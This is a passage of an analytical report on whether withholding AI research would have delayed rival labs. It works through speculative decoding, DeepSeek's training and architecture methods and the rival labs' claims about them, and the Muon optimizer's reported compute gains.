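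Patent disputes offer something closer to a rate. In American law a company can infringe a patent without copying anything, so courts rarely have to decide whether it did. Cotropia and Lemley (2009), in *Copying in Patent Law*, looked for signs of copying in a random sample of complaints and in published decisions. Of 1,871 decisions, 129 (6.89%) mentioned an allegation of copying and 33 (1.76%) included a finding of copying. Pharmaceutical and chemical cases made up more than half of the allegations and two thirds of the reported findings, so hardly any patent holders in other industries accused the defendant of copying.

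We can't conclude from this that AI labs find 98% of techniques for themselves. A patent holder can win without proving copying, so some defendants may have copied without anyone raising it. The sample also includes only companies accused of using the invention, so it leaves out competitors that never thought of it. Someone deciding whether to publish a technique needs to know how many labs haven't thought of it. Copying from papers is also legal, free and normal in AI, as the spread of FlashAttention showed.

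A third line of research looks at what happens to scientists who lose a race. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied biologists who work out the shapes of proteins and deposit their results in a shared database, the Protein Data Bank. Hill and Stein used the database to identify teams that had been working on the same protein and see which came first. The losing teams received 21% fewer citations and, according to a 2023 draft of the paper, were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all. Scientists expected a far larger penalty, guessing that a scooped project would lose 59% of its citations, according to Kellogg Insight (2025), a magazine of Northwestern University's business school.

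The 2.6% figure is the most relevant to withholding research. When two teams are close to a result, the second nearly always publishes even after losing, so it would presumably also publish if the first team kept quiet. But teams might take longer if they expected fewer rivals to publish. Kellogg Insight reports that biologists in the most competitive races deposited their results two months sooner than others, and that their work was significantly worse.

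These results are also hard to carry over to AI. Hill and Stein began with races they knew had happened, so their figures can't measure how often a second team exists. Every biologist in such a race also knows the protein has a shape to find, but an AI researcher often doesn't know whether an improvement exists until somebody reports it. And a company that loses a race can use its own method without publishing anything, which leaves no record to count. At best, such rates could serve as a rough starting estimate.

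### What withholding one paper would have changed

For speculative decoding, the publication dates are better evidence than any general rate. If Google Research had withheld its November 2022 paper, DeepMind's would still have given every lab the same rule by February 2023. The months gained for this rule, the third factor in the product for counterfactual impact, could therefore have been at most about three.

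If DeepMind had withheld its paper instead, the rule would still have been public, but labs would have lacked the test on a large model. That test may have mattered, because a lab serving a model with hundreds of billions of parameters had more reason to trust a result from Chinchilla than one from a model with 11 billion. Xia and colleagues write that DeepMind's paper received the most attention because it was the first to show the method working on a model as large as Chinchilla.

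But Alphabet owned both teams. A company-wide rule like the one Google DeepMind later adopted could have stopped both papers, making the three-month gap irrelevant. Labs would still have had the 2018 paper and the one from Peking University and Microsoft. These were enough to build an exact version for greedy decoding, where the program only has to check whether each draft token is the one the large model would have chosen. For random sampling, labs would have had to find the missing rule, which can be proved in a few lines of algebra. Somebody would probably have looked for it soon, because generating text with large models was becoming expensive.

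However, the exact rule came four years after the first paper made the idea public. Weak draft models may explain part of the delay, as Xia and colleagues think. Another likely reason is that models were much smaller in 2018, so there was less money in making them write faster. Someone deciding whether to withhold the 2018 paper could not have assumed that three other teams were about to publish.

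None of the four papers reveals whether OpenAI or Anthropic already used such a method. Before publishing, Leviathan and colleagues measured acceptance rates of 0.57 to 0.75 on LaMDA, Google's 137-billion-parameter dialogue model, but they had built the method only for T5. This is evidence that Google knew of the method before publication, but not that it had used it in a product. According to the team's retrospective, Google was using speculative decoding in several products by December 2024, including the AI-written summaries in its search engine.

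### Later extensions

Most of the later work tried to produce better drafts. *Medusa* (2024) reused the extra output layers of 2018, but had each layer propose several candidates, and the large model checked many combinations of them in one pass. This made generation 2.3 to 2.8 times as fast, mostly in tests with one request at a time, as when a person runs a model on their own computer. EAGLE, from another group, trained a small draft model that takes the large model's internal values as its input.

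Before EAGLE, Chen and colleagues at DeepMind had listed a similar option, feeding some of the large model's internal values into the draft model. They expected such designs to draft well, but considered them less practical at large scale because the designs needed a lot of data from the large model or changes to it. EAGLE's results therefore gave DeepMind grounds to reconsider an idea it already knew.

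*Unlocking Efficiency in Large Language Model Inference* (2024), a survey, compared speculative decoding methods on the same models. In one test with Vicuna-33B, an open-weight model, the plain method with a separate draft model ran 1.79 times as fast as ordinary generation, Medusa 2.22 times and EAGLE 2.81 times. *EAGLE-3* (2025) reports an average speedup of 4.12 times for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.85 times for EAGLE-2.

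Anyone who runs an open-weight model can now use speculative decoding without writing the code from scratch. *SpecForge* (2026) provides free software for training draft models, and *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) cites instructions for speculative decoding in vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, and in NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM. *Supercharging LLM inference on Google TPUs* (Yu, Mu and Ran, May 2026) describes EAGLE-3 as the mainstream method on Google's chips and announces a faster one, DFlash, whose draft model writes a whole block of tokens in one pass. Researchers at the University of California San Diego had added DFlash to vLLM with advice from Google engineers. In the researchers' own test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, DFlash gave a speed-up of 2.29 and EAGLE-3 gave 1.30. The EAGLE-3 paper reports 4.44 for a Llama model of the same size,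 but with different chips, software and settings.

Google Research's *A new era of innovation* (2026) credits the company's research teams with developing two extensions of speculative decoding, "block verification" and "tree-structured drafting", the latter of which explores several possible continuations at once. The same post, as quoted in sysdesign-wiki's *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, credits this work for that model's speed. Outside researchers had published ways to check a tree of drafts by 2023. Google's teams may have learned from those researchers, or may have had the idea first and kept it private. Leviathan and colleagues wrote in their 2024 retrospective that outside work, including methods with several drafts instead of one, had sped up the industry's adoption of speculative decoding.

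The three-month gap between the Google Research and DeepMind papers does not apply to these extensions. No other team is known to have been about to publish EAGLE's design when it came out, so withholding it might have delayed the design by a year or more. A lab would still have lost less speed than EAGLE's headline figure suggests, because other methods also sped up decoding. A developer without EAGLE could have used Medusa, which was about a fifth slower in the survey's Vicuna test.

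## DeepSeek's published methods and rivals' claims to have known them

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company that releases open-weight models with detailed reports on how it trained them. It released V2 in May 2024, V3 in December 2024, and R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in January 2025. R1 drew so much attention that senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind commented publicly on how much of the work was new. Such comments are rare, but these came from competitors.

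### Storing less for each token

To generate each new token, a transformer uses the keys and values of every earlier token. Programs keep these in memory, in the key-value cache, instead of recalculating them. The cache grows with the text, and the chips have to read all of it for every new token.

DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers with 128 attention heads each, and each head uses a key and a value of 128 numbers. An ordinary cache would therefore hold 2 × 128 × 128, or 32,768, numbers per token in every layer. Multi-head latent attention (MLA), which DeepSeek introduced with V2, stores only 576. DeepSeek describes the steps in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024):

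1. The model multiplies the token's list of 7,168 numbers by a matrix that shortens it to 512. It stores this short list, the latent vector, in place of the keys and values.
2. It also stores one extra key of 64 numbers, which all the heads share and which carries the token's position in the text.
3. When a later token needs the keys and values, two more matrices expand the latent vector into a separate key and value for every head.

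A program can avoid the third step, which would otherwise take a lot of computation. If *q* is the new token's query, *c* is an old token's latent vector and *U* is the matrix that expands *c* into a key, the score is *q · (Uc)*, which equals *(Uᵀq) · c*. The program can therefore transform one new query instead of expanding thousands of old latent vectors into keys, and a similar rearrangement works for the values. The position key has to stay separate because the model marks position by rotating keys, and a rotation between *q* and *U* that differed for every token would prevent this rearrangement.

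V3 accepts texts of up to about 128,000 tokens. At two bytes per number, an ordinary cache for a text that long would take up about 512 gigabytes, while MLA's takes up about 9. But few developers would have used the ordinary cache for a model like this. Google researchers had published ways for heads to share keys and values in 2019 and 2023, and Meta's Llama 3 models kept only eight sets of keys and values per layer. In a model of V3's dimensions, eight sets would mean 2,048 numbers per token in each layer. MLA's cache is therefore 57 times smaller than the ordinary one, but only 3.6 times smaller than one using a method that was already common.

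### Many small experts

Most of a large transformer's parameters are in the part of each layer that processes each token separately. A mixture of experts divides this part into many smaller networks, called "experts", and sends each token to only a few of them. Nearly every layer of V3 has one expert that handles all tokens and 256 others. A small component called a router picks eight of the 256 for each token. V3 therefore uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, or 5.5%, on each token. V2 used 21 billion of 236 billion, or 8.9%. The amount of arithmetic falls roughly in proportion to the share of parameters used, although the chips still have to hold every parameter in memory.

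Google had developed this kind of model years earlier, and DeepSeek compares its design with GShard, a Google system. DeepSeek used more experts and made each one smaller. Running 8 experts chosen from 256 takes the same amount of arithmetic as running one chosen from 32 that are each eight times as large, but it allows about 410 trillion combinations instead of 32.

Routers tend to overuse a few experts, which leaves the others poorly trained and their chips idle. Earlier developers added a penalty for uneven use, but a strong penalty makes the model worse at its main task. DeepSeek instead adds an adjustable number to each expert's score when the router chooses among them. After every training step, the number is lowered for overused experts and raised for underused ones. In a test on a model with 229 billion parameters, using this method instead of the penalty raised the score on the programming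 test HumanEval from 40.2 to 46.3, but lowered the score on the general knowledge test MMLU from 68.3 to 67.2.

DeepSeek also tried an older kind of penalty, but measured balance over a whole batch of texts instead of within each text. On small models, this worked as well as DeepSeek's new method. A lab already using a batch-wide penalty would have gained little from the new method, even if nobody there had thought of it.

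DeepSeek spread the experts in each layer over 64 chips in eight machines, and sending tokens between machines took about as long as the calculations. DeepSeek wrote a schedule that sends tokens and runs calculations at the same time. It especially needed this schedule because it trained on H800s, a version of NVIDIA's H100 with slower connections between chips, made for China under American export rules. The schedule was probably less useful to American labs, which had faster connections.

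### Training in 8-bit numbers

Developers usually trained large models with 16-bit numbers. Eight-bit numbers take half the memory and in theory double the speed of the main multiplications, but 8 bits can represent at most 256 values. A program therefore scales each table of numbers to fit the available range, and a single very large number can cause the small ones to round to zero.

DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups, so that an outlier affects only its own group. The groups were 128 numbers for the values passing through the model and blocks of 128 by 128 for the parameters. DeepSeek found that the H800 kept running totals to only about 14 bits when multiplying 8-bit numbers, which caused errors of up to nearly 2% in one test, so its program moves each total into 32-bit storage after every 128 numbers. Attention, the router and a few other sensitive parts stayed at higher precision.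 In trial runs on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit numbers.

DeepSeek says it was the first to validate 8-bit training on an extremely large model. But Inflection AI had announced in November 2023 that it trained its Inflection-2 model partly in 8-bit numbers on 5,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Inflection didn't publish its method, whereas DeepSeek described how many numbers shared each scaling factor, how it kept running totals accurate, and which parts of the model it kept at higher precision. DeepSeek also acknowledges that its use of small groups of numbers, each with its own scaling factor, resembles a number format NVIDIA had already announced for its next chips.

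### Scoring answers against each other

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Training has to compare each score with the expected score, because a correct answer to an easy question teaches the model little. PPO, a method OpenAI researchers published in 2017, trains a second network, the value model, to predict the score.

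DeepSeek's alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), seven months before OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. GRPO has the model answer the same question several times and compares the answers with each other. The advantage of answer *i*, which determines how strongly training encourages it, is

*Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores*

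where *rᵢ* is the answer's score. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct and score 1, while the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the model gets a question right every time or wrong every time, no answer stands out and it learns nothing from that question.

PPO ordinarily keeps the model being trained, a fixed reference copy and a value model in memory. GRPO does not need the value model, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, but it usually samples many more answers per question.

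In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek applied GRPO to the V3 base model, sampling 16 answers per question. It rewarded only correct final answers and the right format, and gave the model no human examples of reasoning. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. For R1, DeepSeek added further stages of training, partly to make the text more readable. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, compared with the 79.2% that OpenAI reported for o1. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5% and o1 scored 75.7%.

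### What the training cost leaves out

DeepSeek puts the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. This excludes earlier research and all experiments on architecture, methods and data. R1 cost another $294,000, excluding V3 and the preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model. Others often repeated DeepSeek's figures without mentioning the exclusions. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), for instance, summarises V3 as costing about $5.5 million.

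The number is believable for what it covers. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so V3's 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens require about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Dividing that by the chip-hours DeepSeek reports for the main training run gives about 340 trillion operations per second per chip, roughly a third of the H800's maximum for 16-bit numbers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted the figure in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), but noted that outsiders can verify a model's size and not how many tokens it trained on. He also cited unconfirmed reports that DeepSeek owned 50,000 chips, worth about $1 billion.

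### What rivals claimed and what they conceded

Amodei called V3 "the real innovation". He singled out DeepSeek's management of the key-value cache (MLA) and its success in pushing mixtures of experts further than before (the small experts). He found R1 much less interesting as engineering because he thought it essentially replicated o1. He also wrote that Anthropic, DeepSeek and many other companies had found that reinforcement learning greatly improves reasoning.

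Amodei's main argument was about cost. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about fourfold a year. V3 came roughly a year after the leading American models and was, by his estimate, about a factor of two behind them, so normal progress would have made it eight times cheaper. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's". If that means $30 million, V3 was only about five times cheaper. But the conclusion depends heavily on his guess about the trend. A 2020 estimate by his own team, which left out hardware and some kinds of efficiency, was 1.68-fold a year. At that rate, normal progress would have made V3 only about 3.4 times cheaper, so it did better than expected.

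Even if V3 was exactly on trend, American labs may not have had DeepSeek's methods. Two companies can cut costs equally fast with different techniques, and each can then adopt the other's. Amodei seems to have expected this, since he wrote that both American and Chinese labs would soon apply DeepSeek's innovations "to the extent that US labs haven't already discovered them". He thought they would spend the savings on better models, which is the performance effect Heim and Pilz describe.

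In a post on X in late January 2025, Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, congratulated DeepSeek and wrote that it had "independently found" some of the core ideas that OpenAI had already discovered on its way to o1. Chen didn't list the ideas, and his claim was about o1, so it doesn't cover MLA, small experts or 8-bit training.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made the broadest claim. At a Google event in Paris in February 2025, he said there was "no actual new scientific advance" and that DeepSeek was using known techniques, NBC Miami reports. According to Slashdot's *DeepMind Chief Dismisses DeepSeek's AI Breakthrough as 'Known Techniques'*, he added that Google and DeepMind had invented many of them. He conceded that the engineering was extremely good and that DeepSeek's work was probably the best he had seen from China.

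### How far to believe them

All three had reasons to make DeepSeek's work look familiar. According to Slashdot, its launch had set off a $1 trillion fall in American share prices, and investors wanted to know whether the large labs had overspent. Amodei was also arguing for tighter limits on chip exports to China, and a surprise breakthrough on restricted chips would have weakened his case. Hugging Face's *Anthropic CEO* pointed out that Anthropic had no reasoning model on sale, so it might want to downplay R1. Hugging Face had its own interest, since it hosts open-weight models like DeepSeek's.

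People with other interests made similar judgements. Wendy Chang, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, says in UTS's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* that many of the approaches weren't new but combining them was "a remarkable feat". A Chinese engineer rebutting Amodei in Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* also thought DeepSeek's strength was engineering, not a new architecture. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave DeepSeek more credit. Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work* quotes him as saying that it "came up with new ideas" and built them on other people's work. He was a prominent advocate of open research, which his remark supported.

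However, Chang and the engineer could judge only whether the ideas were already public. Hassabis's claim is also easiest to confirm in that sense, because Google's papers on mixtures of experts are public. A lab can know a public idea without having DeepSeek's version of it, just as researchers knew about blockwise attention before they had FlashAttention. Google's papers don't show whether it also had a cache as small as MLA's in 2024.

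Release dates support rivals' claims that they could already train reasoning models when DeepSeek published R1. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, four months before R1, so it must have had a working method by then. Google released an experimental reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, in December 2024. Anthropic released its first, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about five weeks after R1. That is too little time to develop a model from scratch, which supports Amodei's statement that Anthropic already knew the approach. But none of these releases shows whether the lab used GRPO, PPO or another training algorithm.

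OpenAI also told the Financial Times that it had proof that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, spoke of "substantial evidence" but gave no details (Fortune, 2025). Chen's praise could still be accurate, since a company can find a training method by itself and also use a rival's text as data. If DeepSeek did train on OpenAI's output, less of its performance would come from its published methods, and anyone copying those methods would gain less than its results suggest.

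Training on OpenAI's outputs seems unlikely to matter much for R1. OpenAI did not show users o1's full reasoning, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied it. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face says he can't be completely sure that R1 did not train on OpenAI's examples, but he thinks other groups' attempts to replicate R1 suggest that the recipe works without them.

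Amodei's concessions deserve more weight than any of the claims of prior knowledge. A chief executive gains little by calling a competitor's work "genuine and impressive", and Amodei knew what Anthropic used. If Anthropic had been using an equivalent of MLA, he would probably have described it as standard, as he did R1. But he could speak only for Anthropic, and he may have been comparing V3 with published work to avoid revealing Anthropic's own methods.

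### Who took up the methods

Developers trailing the frontier learned from DeepSeek, and they say so in their own papers. Alibaba's 2025 report on its Qwen3 models cites DeepSeek for both small experts and GRPO. In the same year Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, built Kimi K2 with MLA and a layout close to V3's, with 384 experts per layer. *Hardware-Centric Analysis of DeepSeek's Multi-Head Latent Attention* (2025) cites two papers from early 2025 on fitting MLA into other transformers. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (January 2026) trains a model to play Go with GRPO, which it describes as "a widely used RL method".

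Meta had far more computing power than DeepSeek, although its models trailed the best. In January 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Meta had set up four "war rooms" to study DeepSeek, two of them to find out how it had cut its costs. This suggests that Meta didn't already know everything in DeepSeek's reports, though the story relied on unnamed sources and a large company might investigate any rival that alarmed its investors. In February 2025 Meta researchers published SWE-RL, which uses DeepSeek's GRPO method to train models to fix software.

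The frontier labs published no papers about their main models comparable to DeepSeek's, so their silence about its methods is not evidence that they ignored them. Amodei's prediction that American labs would apply any of these methods they lacked is the closest to a public statement of intent.

Because DeepSeek needed savings more than richer labs did, it may also have found some that they missed. Liang Wenfeng, its founder, said in 2024 that its problem had never been money but the export controls on advanced chips, according to UTS. Amodei thinks DeepSeek was not much shorter of chips than American labs and that the controls weren't the main reason for its innovations. If Liang is right, the number of researchers at a frontier lab is a poor guide to whether it has a given technique, since they may have had less reason to look for it.

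### Method by method

| Method | Public forerunners | Did frontier labs already have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-head latent attention | Heads that share keys and values | Probably new to at least one lab |
| Mixture of experts in general | Google's papers | Known, and in use at Google |
| DeepSeek's many small experts | GShard and other coarser designs | Undetermined |
| 8-bit training | NVIDIA's software, Inflection-2 | Idea probably known, recipe undetermined |
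| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | o1, without its method | Known, and in use at OpenAI |
| GRPO | PPO, and averages over several samples | Undetermined |

MLA has the best claim to be new. The only lab leader who discussed DeepSeek's handling of the cache in any detail called it innovative, and neither Chen nor Hassabis mentioned it. But every lab knew the cache was a problem and already had at least the public methods for shrinking it, so adopting MLA would have shrunk it further by a factor closer to 3.6 than to 57. The cost of running the whole model would not have fallen by the same factor.

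Google announced in February 2024, before DeepSeek released V2, that Gemini 1.5 was a mixture of experts, so the general design was already in use. The announcement didn't give the number or size of the experts. Amodei's remark that DeepSeek had pushed the method further suggests that DeepSeek's version was new to Anthropic, but OpenAI and Google may have taken the method just as far.

Any lab buying NVIDIA's newest chips knew that they supported 8-bit training, and Inflection had used it at scale a year before V3. DeepSeek's fixes for the H800 could still have saved a lab some weeks of debugging on the closely related H100. They would have been much less useful to Google, which trains on its own chips.

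GRPO is the hardest method to judge. It is simple, and Kool, van Hoof and Welling had proposed comparing a model's answer with its other answers in 2019, so a lab working on reasoning could easily have found it or something better. OpenAI had a working method before R1 and had no obvious need to switch. It is equally unclear whether the labs already knew that a strong base model can learn to reason without any human examples, as R1-Zero showed. Amodei doesn't discuss R1-Zero, and Chen's "core ideas" may or may not include its result.

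## Muon, an optimizer first published in a blog post

Muon is an optimizer, a rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Keller Jordan and six colleagues described it in a blog post in 2024, after using it to set a record in a public contest to train a small language model quickly. Within a year, Moonshot AI had used a version of it to train Kimi K2, and OpenAI had hired Jordan. These events suggest that a frontier lab lacked the idea, although Google researchers had published a close relative in 2018. Researchers still disagree about how much compute Muon saves on large models.

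### How Muon changes an update

Most developers have trained their language models with an optimizer called AdamW. After each batch of text, the training program calculates a gradient for every parameter, which measures how much the error would rise or fall if that parameter increased slightly. AdamW keeps two running averages per parameter, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. It moves the parameter in proportion to the first average divided by the square root of the second, so parameters with small gradients move about as far as those with large ones. It also shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, a technique called weight decay.

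AdamW treats every parameter separately, but most of a transformer's parameters belong to matrices, tables of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. Muon works on a whole matrix *W* at once:

*M = μ × old M + G*

*O = M, made nearly orthogonal*

*new W = W − η × O*

Here *G* is the matrix of gradients, and the momentum *M* is a running total of gradients that gives older ones less weight. The number *μ* is usually 0.95, and *η* is the learning rate, which sets the step size.

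Suppose *M* has the rows (3, 2) and (2, 3). Multiplying it by the list (1, 1) gives (5, 5), which is five times as long. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1) again, so the length doesn't change. These stretching factors, 5 and 1, are the matrix's singular values. An update with this matrix changes the layer's response to (1, 1) five times as much as its response to (1, −1).

Orthogonalising keeps the directions but sets every singular value to 1. In the example, this gives the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so both lists count equally. On the first training step, AdamW in effect keeps only the sign of each entry, which gives the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1). That matrix doubles the first list and turns the second into zeros, so AdamW's update would ignore the weaker direction.

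Jordan and his colleagues found that a few directions dominate real updates in a similar way, and speculated that the rare directions matter for learning. *Muon is Not That Special* (Shumaylov, Da Costa et al., 2026) disputes this explanation, arguing that random or inverted singular values work just as well as equal ones.

Calculating the singular values exactly would be too slow, so Muon approximates the result with a method called Newton–Schulz iteration. It first divides *M* by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so that no singular value exceeds 1. Then it repeats one formula five times:

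*new X = 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X*

The formula needs only additions and matrix multiplications, which GPUs do quickly. Each repetition replaces every singular value *x* with 3.4445*x* − 4.7750*x*³ + 2.0315*x*⁵. In the example, the two values start at 0.98 and 0.20 and finish at 0.72 and 0.80, which gives the rows (0.76, −0.04) and (−0.04, 0.76). The resulting matrix is only roughly orthogonal, but Jordan and his colleagues found that values between about 0.7 and 1.3 did no harm. They therefore chose coefficients that raise small values quickly, even though the values never settle at exactly 1.

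Muon's extra arithmetic is at most *5m/B* of the training total, where *m* is the width of the model and *B* is the number of tokens in a batch. This is 0.7% for the small model in the contest and would be 0.5% for Meta's Llama model with 405 billion parameters. Muon also stores one running value per parameter, while AdamW stores two. In *Muon optimizer*, the code repository, Jordan recommends Muon only for the weight matrices in the hidden layers, and AdamW for the first and last layers and all parameter vectors.

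### A contest instead of a paper

Entrants in the contest, known as the NanoGPT speedrun, compete to train a small GPT-2-style model to a fixed level of error on eight H100 chips in the shortest time. The record table in *modded nanogpt*, the contest's code repository, starts at 45 minutes in May 2024. Jordan cut this to 31.4 minutes in June by tuning the learning rate and changing how the model represents the position of each token. In early October he and Jeremy Bernstein introduced Muon, which cut the record to 24.9 minutes, and improvements to Muon a week later cut it to 22.3. Muon therefore sped up training by a factor of 1.26 at first and 1.41 after the improvements. Jordan's June changes, which kept the same optimizer, had sped it up by a factor of 1.43.

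Jordan preferred a contest because he distrusted papers about optimizers. "I only trust speedruns," he said, according to varunneal, who has written about later improvements to Muon. Researchers had announced many optimizers that supposedly beat AdamW by a wide margin, and hardly anyone used them. Companies were spending billions of dollars on training, so Jordan reasoned that they would have adopted a method that worked. He blamed the research for comparing new optimizers with a badly tuned AdamW. In a contest, somebody who tuned AdamW well enough to match Muon could take the record by switching back, since AdamW takes less time per step. By the time of the blog post, seven researchers had set 12 further records, all with Muon. Later improvements to Muon and many other changes have since brought the record down to about 2.2 minutes.

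If Jordan was right about the earlier papers, labs had good reason to ignore most new optimizers, even any that worked. The release gave them a reason to try Muon because it included credible evidence from the contest as well as a formula. Muon has since become the optimizer to beat in a newer version of the contest, where entrants may change only the optimizer and its settings. Prime Intellect, a company that set AI agents to work on this version, describes Muon as the reference.

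The blog post also reported that a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached a target in 10 hours with Muon, compared with 13.3 hours with AdamW. Jordan said he did not know whether Muon would work for models with more than 20 billion parameters, or how to divide its calculations among many chips.

### Moonshot makes it work at scale

Moonshot took up both questions a few months later. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) found that the original Muon's advantage diminished as they trained larger models on more text. Some parameters kept growing until 16-bit numbers could no longer represent the model's values precisely. Jordan's code had no weight decay, so the team added it. In a test on an 800-million-parameter model, the original Muon reduced the error quickly at first, but the version with weight decay finished with a lower error than either the original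 or AdamW.

Moonshot also found that the size of Muon's updates depended on the shape of the matrix. If the longer side of a matrix is 4,096, the entries of Muon's orthogonal update have a typical size of 1/√4096, or 1/64. The typical size for AdamW's updates is usually between 0.2 and 0.4. Moonshot multiplied each Muon update by 0.2 times the square root of the longer side, which makes the typical size 0.2 for any shape. A developer can then switch to Muon and keep the learning rate and weight decay already tuned for AdamW.

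The remaining difficulty was dividing the work among many chips. Large developers split the optimizer's stored numbers across them, which suits AdamW because each chip can update its share independently. Muon's update requires the whole matrix, so in Moonshot's program each chip collects the pieces, orthogonalises the full matrix and keeps only its own part. Moonshot released this code too.

Liu and colleagues then compared the optimizers on five models with between 399 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Muon reached the same error as AdamW with about 52% of the compute, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.9. Liu and colleagues also used Muon to train Moonlight, a mixture of experts with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens. In July 2025 Moonshot released Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters that it trained with MuonClip, a version of Muon that shrinks the query and key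 matrices when attention scores become too large.

*Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* credits Jordan's post for the method and the open questions, and Moonshot then used the result in its main model. No comparable record exists for the frontier labs.

Moonshot's success also depended on the software and model it was using. *Dion3* (2026), which presents a rival optimizer, points out that the training software of the time happened to store matrices in long continuous blocks, so few of them were split between chips. Later versions dropped this arrangement. Kimi K2 also consists mostly of small experts, whose matrices take little compute to orthogonalise, and Moonshot already spread those experts across its chips, which spread Muon's work too. A lab with larger matrices or different software would have had to do more engineering of its own, even with Moonshot's code.

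That engineering has since become easier. PyTorch now includes Muon and offers Moonshot's scaling as an option. NVIDIA's Megatron training software can now assign complete layers to each chip, so that a chip can calculate Muon's updates without fetching pieces from others. Varunneal names GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as another large model trained with Muon. DeepSeek's V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, both open-weight models released in 2026, also use it.

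### Whether the gain survives in large models

A gain of 1.9 would be enormous for a frontier lab. But Moonshot measured it on models hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K2, and its own results suggest that the gain shrinks at larger scale. Liu and colleagues fitted a curve to each optimizer's results, and AdamW's error falls slightly faster than Muon's as compute grows. If both curves continued unchanged, a thousandfold increase in compute would raise the compute Muon needs from 52% to about 68% of what AdamW needs, reducing the gain to about 1.5. Rounding in the published figures alone means the 68% could be anywhere from 59% to 78%.

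The most thorough sceptical comparison is *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, by Wen, Hall and colleagues at Stanford (2025). It tested AdamW and ten alternatives on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues suspected, as Jordan did, that many reported gains came from badly tuned baselines. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made a small model train up to twice as fast, as large an improvement as many new optimizers had claimed.

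They therefore tuned every optimizer separately, changing one setting at a time and keeping any change that clearly helped, until no change did. They did this for several model sizes and amounts of text, then used the results to predict good settings for the largest models. The fastest optimizers, including Muon, all worked on whole matrices. The best speedup over AdamW was 1.4 times for the smallest models, but it fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, the speedup no longer led to better results on ten standard tests, where the model trained with Muon averaged 66.98% and the one trained with AdamW 67.15%. Wen and colleagues extrapolated from 16 runs and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

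It is not obvious why Moonshot found a much larger gain at similar sizes. Liu and colleagues also searched for AdamW's best settings and reused them for Muon, which should have favoured AdamW. But they trained their 545-million-parameter AdamW model at a learning rate of about 0.0009, while Wen and colleagues generally found that rates between 0.004 and 0.008 worked best for 520-million-parameter models. This doesn't prove that Moonshot's baseline was weak, because the two teams used different text and slightly different models.

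*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation for the shrinkage. The best learning rate and weight decay change with a model's width and depth, and they change differently for different optimizers. When Qiu and colleagues at New York University set them using rules that account for this, Muon and two related methods stayed close to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong rules, the advantage quickly disappeared as models grew. A lab that tried Muon on a small model and then scaled it up without adjusting these settings correctly could therefore have concluded that it didn't work.

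Tests on larger models have so far contradicted the prediction for 7 billion parameters. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA found that Muon consistently beat AdamW when training an ordinary transformer with 8 billion parameters and mixtures of experts with up to 72 billion. The difference mattered most with very large batches. A developer with more chips can process more text before each update, but beyond some point the model learns little more from a larger batch. With batches of up to 100 million tokens, Muon kept working well while AdamW got worse. Academic teams rarely have enough chips to need such batches, so their experiments would miss this benefit, which is most valuable to the largest developers. However, Khona and colleagues did not tune each optimizer as exhaustively as Wen and colleagues had. Instead, they matched the size of the optimizers'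 updates so that they could carry over learning rates.

Badly tuned baselines also remain a problem in research on improving Muon. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examines a version of Muon with a different weight decay schedule, which at first seemed to give a compute-equivalent gain of 1.52. Most of that gain disappeared once ordinary Muon used its own best setting, although the small remaining gain grew with model size.

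These differences greatly affect the counterfactual impact of publishing Muon. Because the product uses the logarithm of the gain, a gain of 1.9 counts nearly seven times as much as one of 1.1. Nobody outside the frontier labs has measured the gain for a frontier lab's main model.

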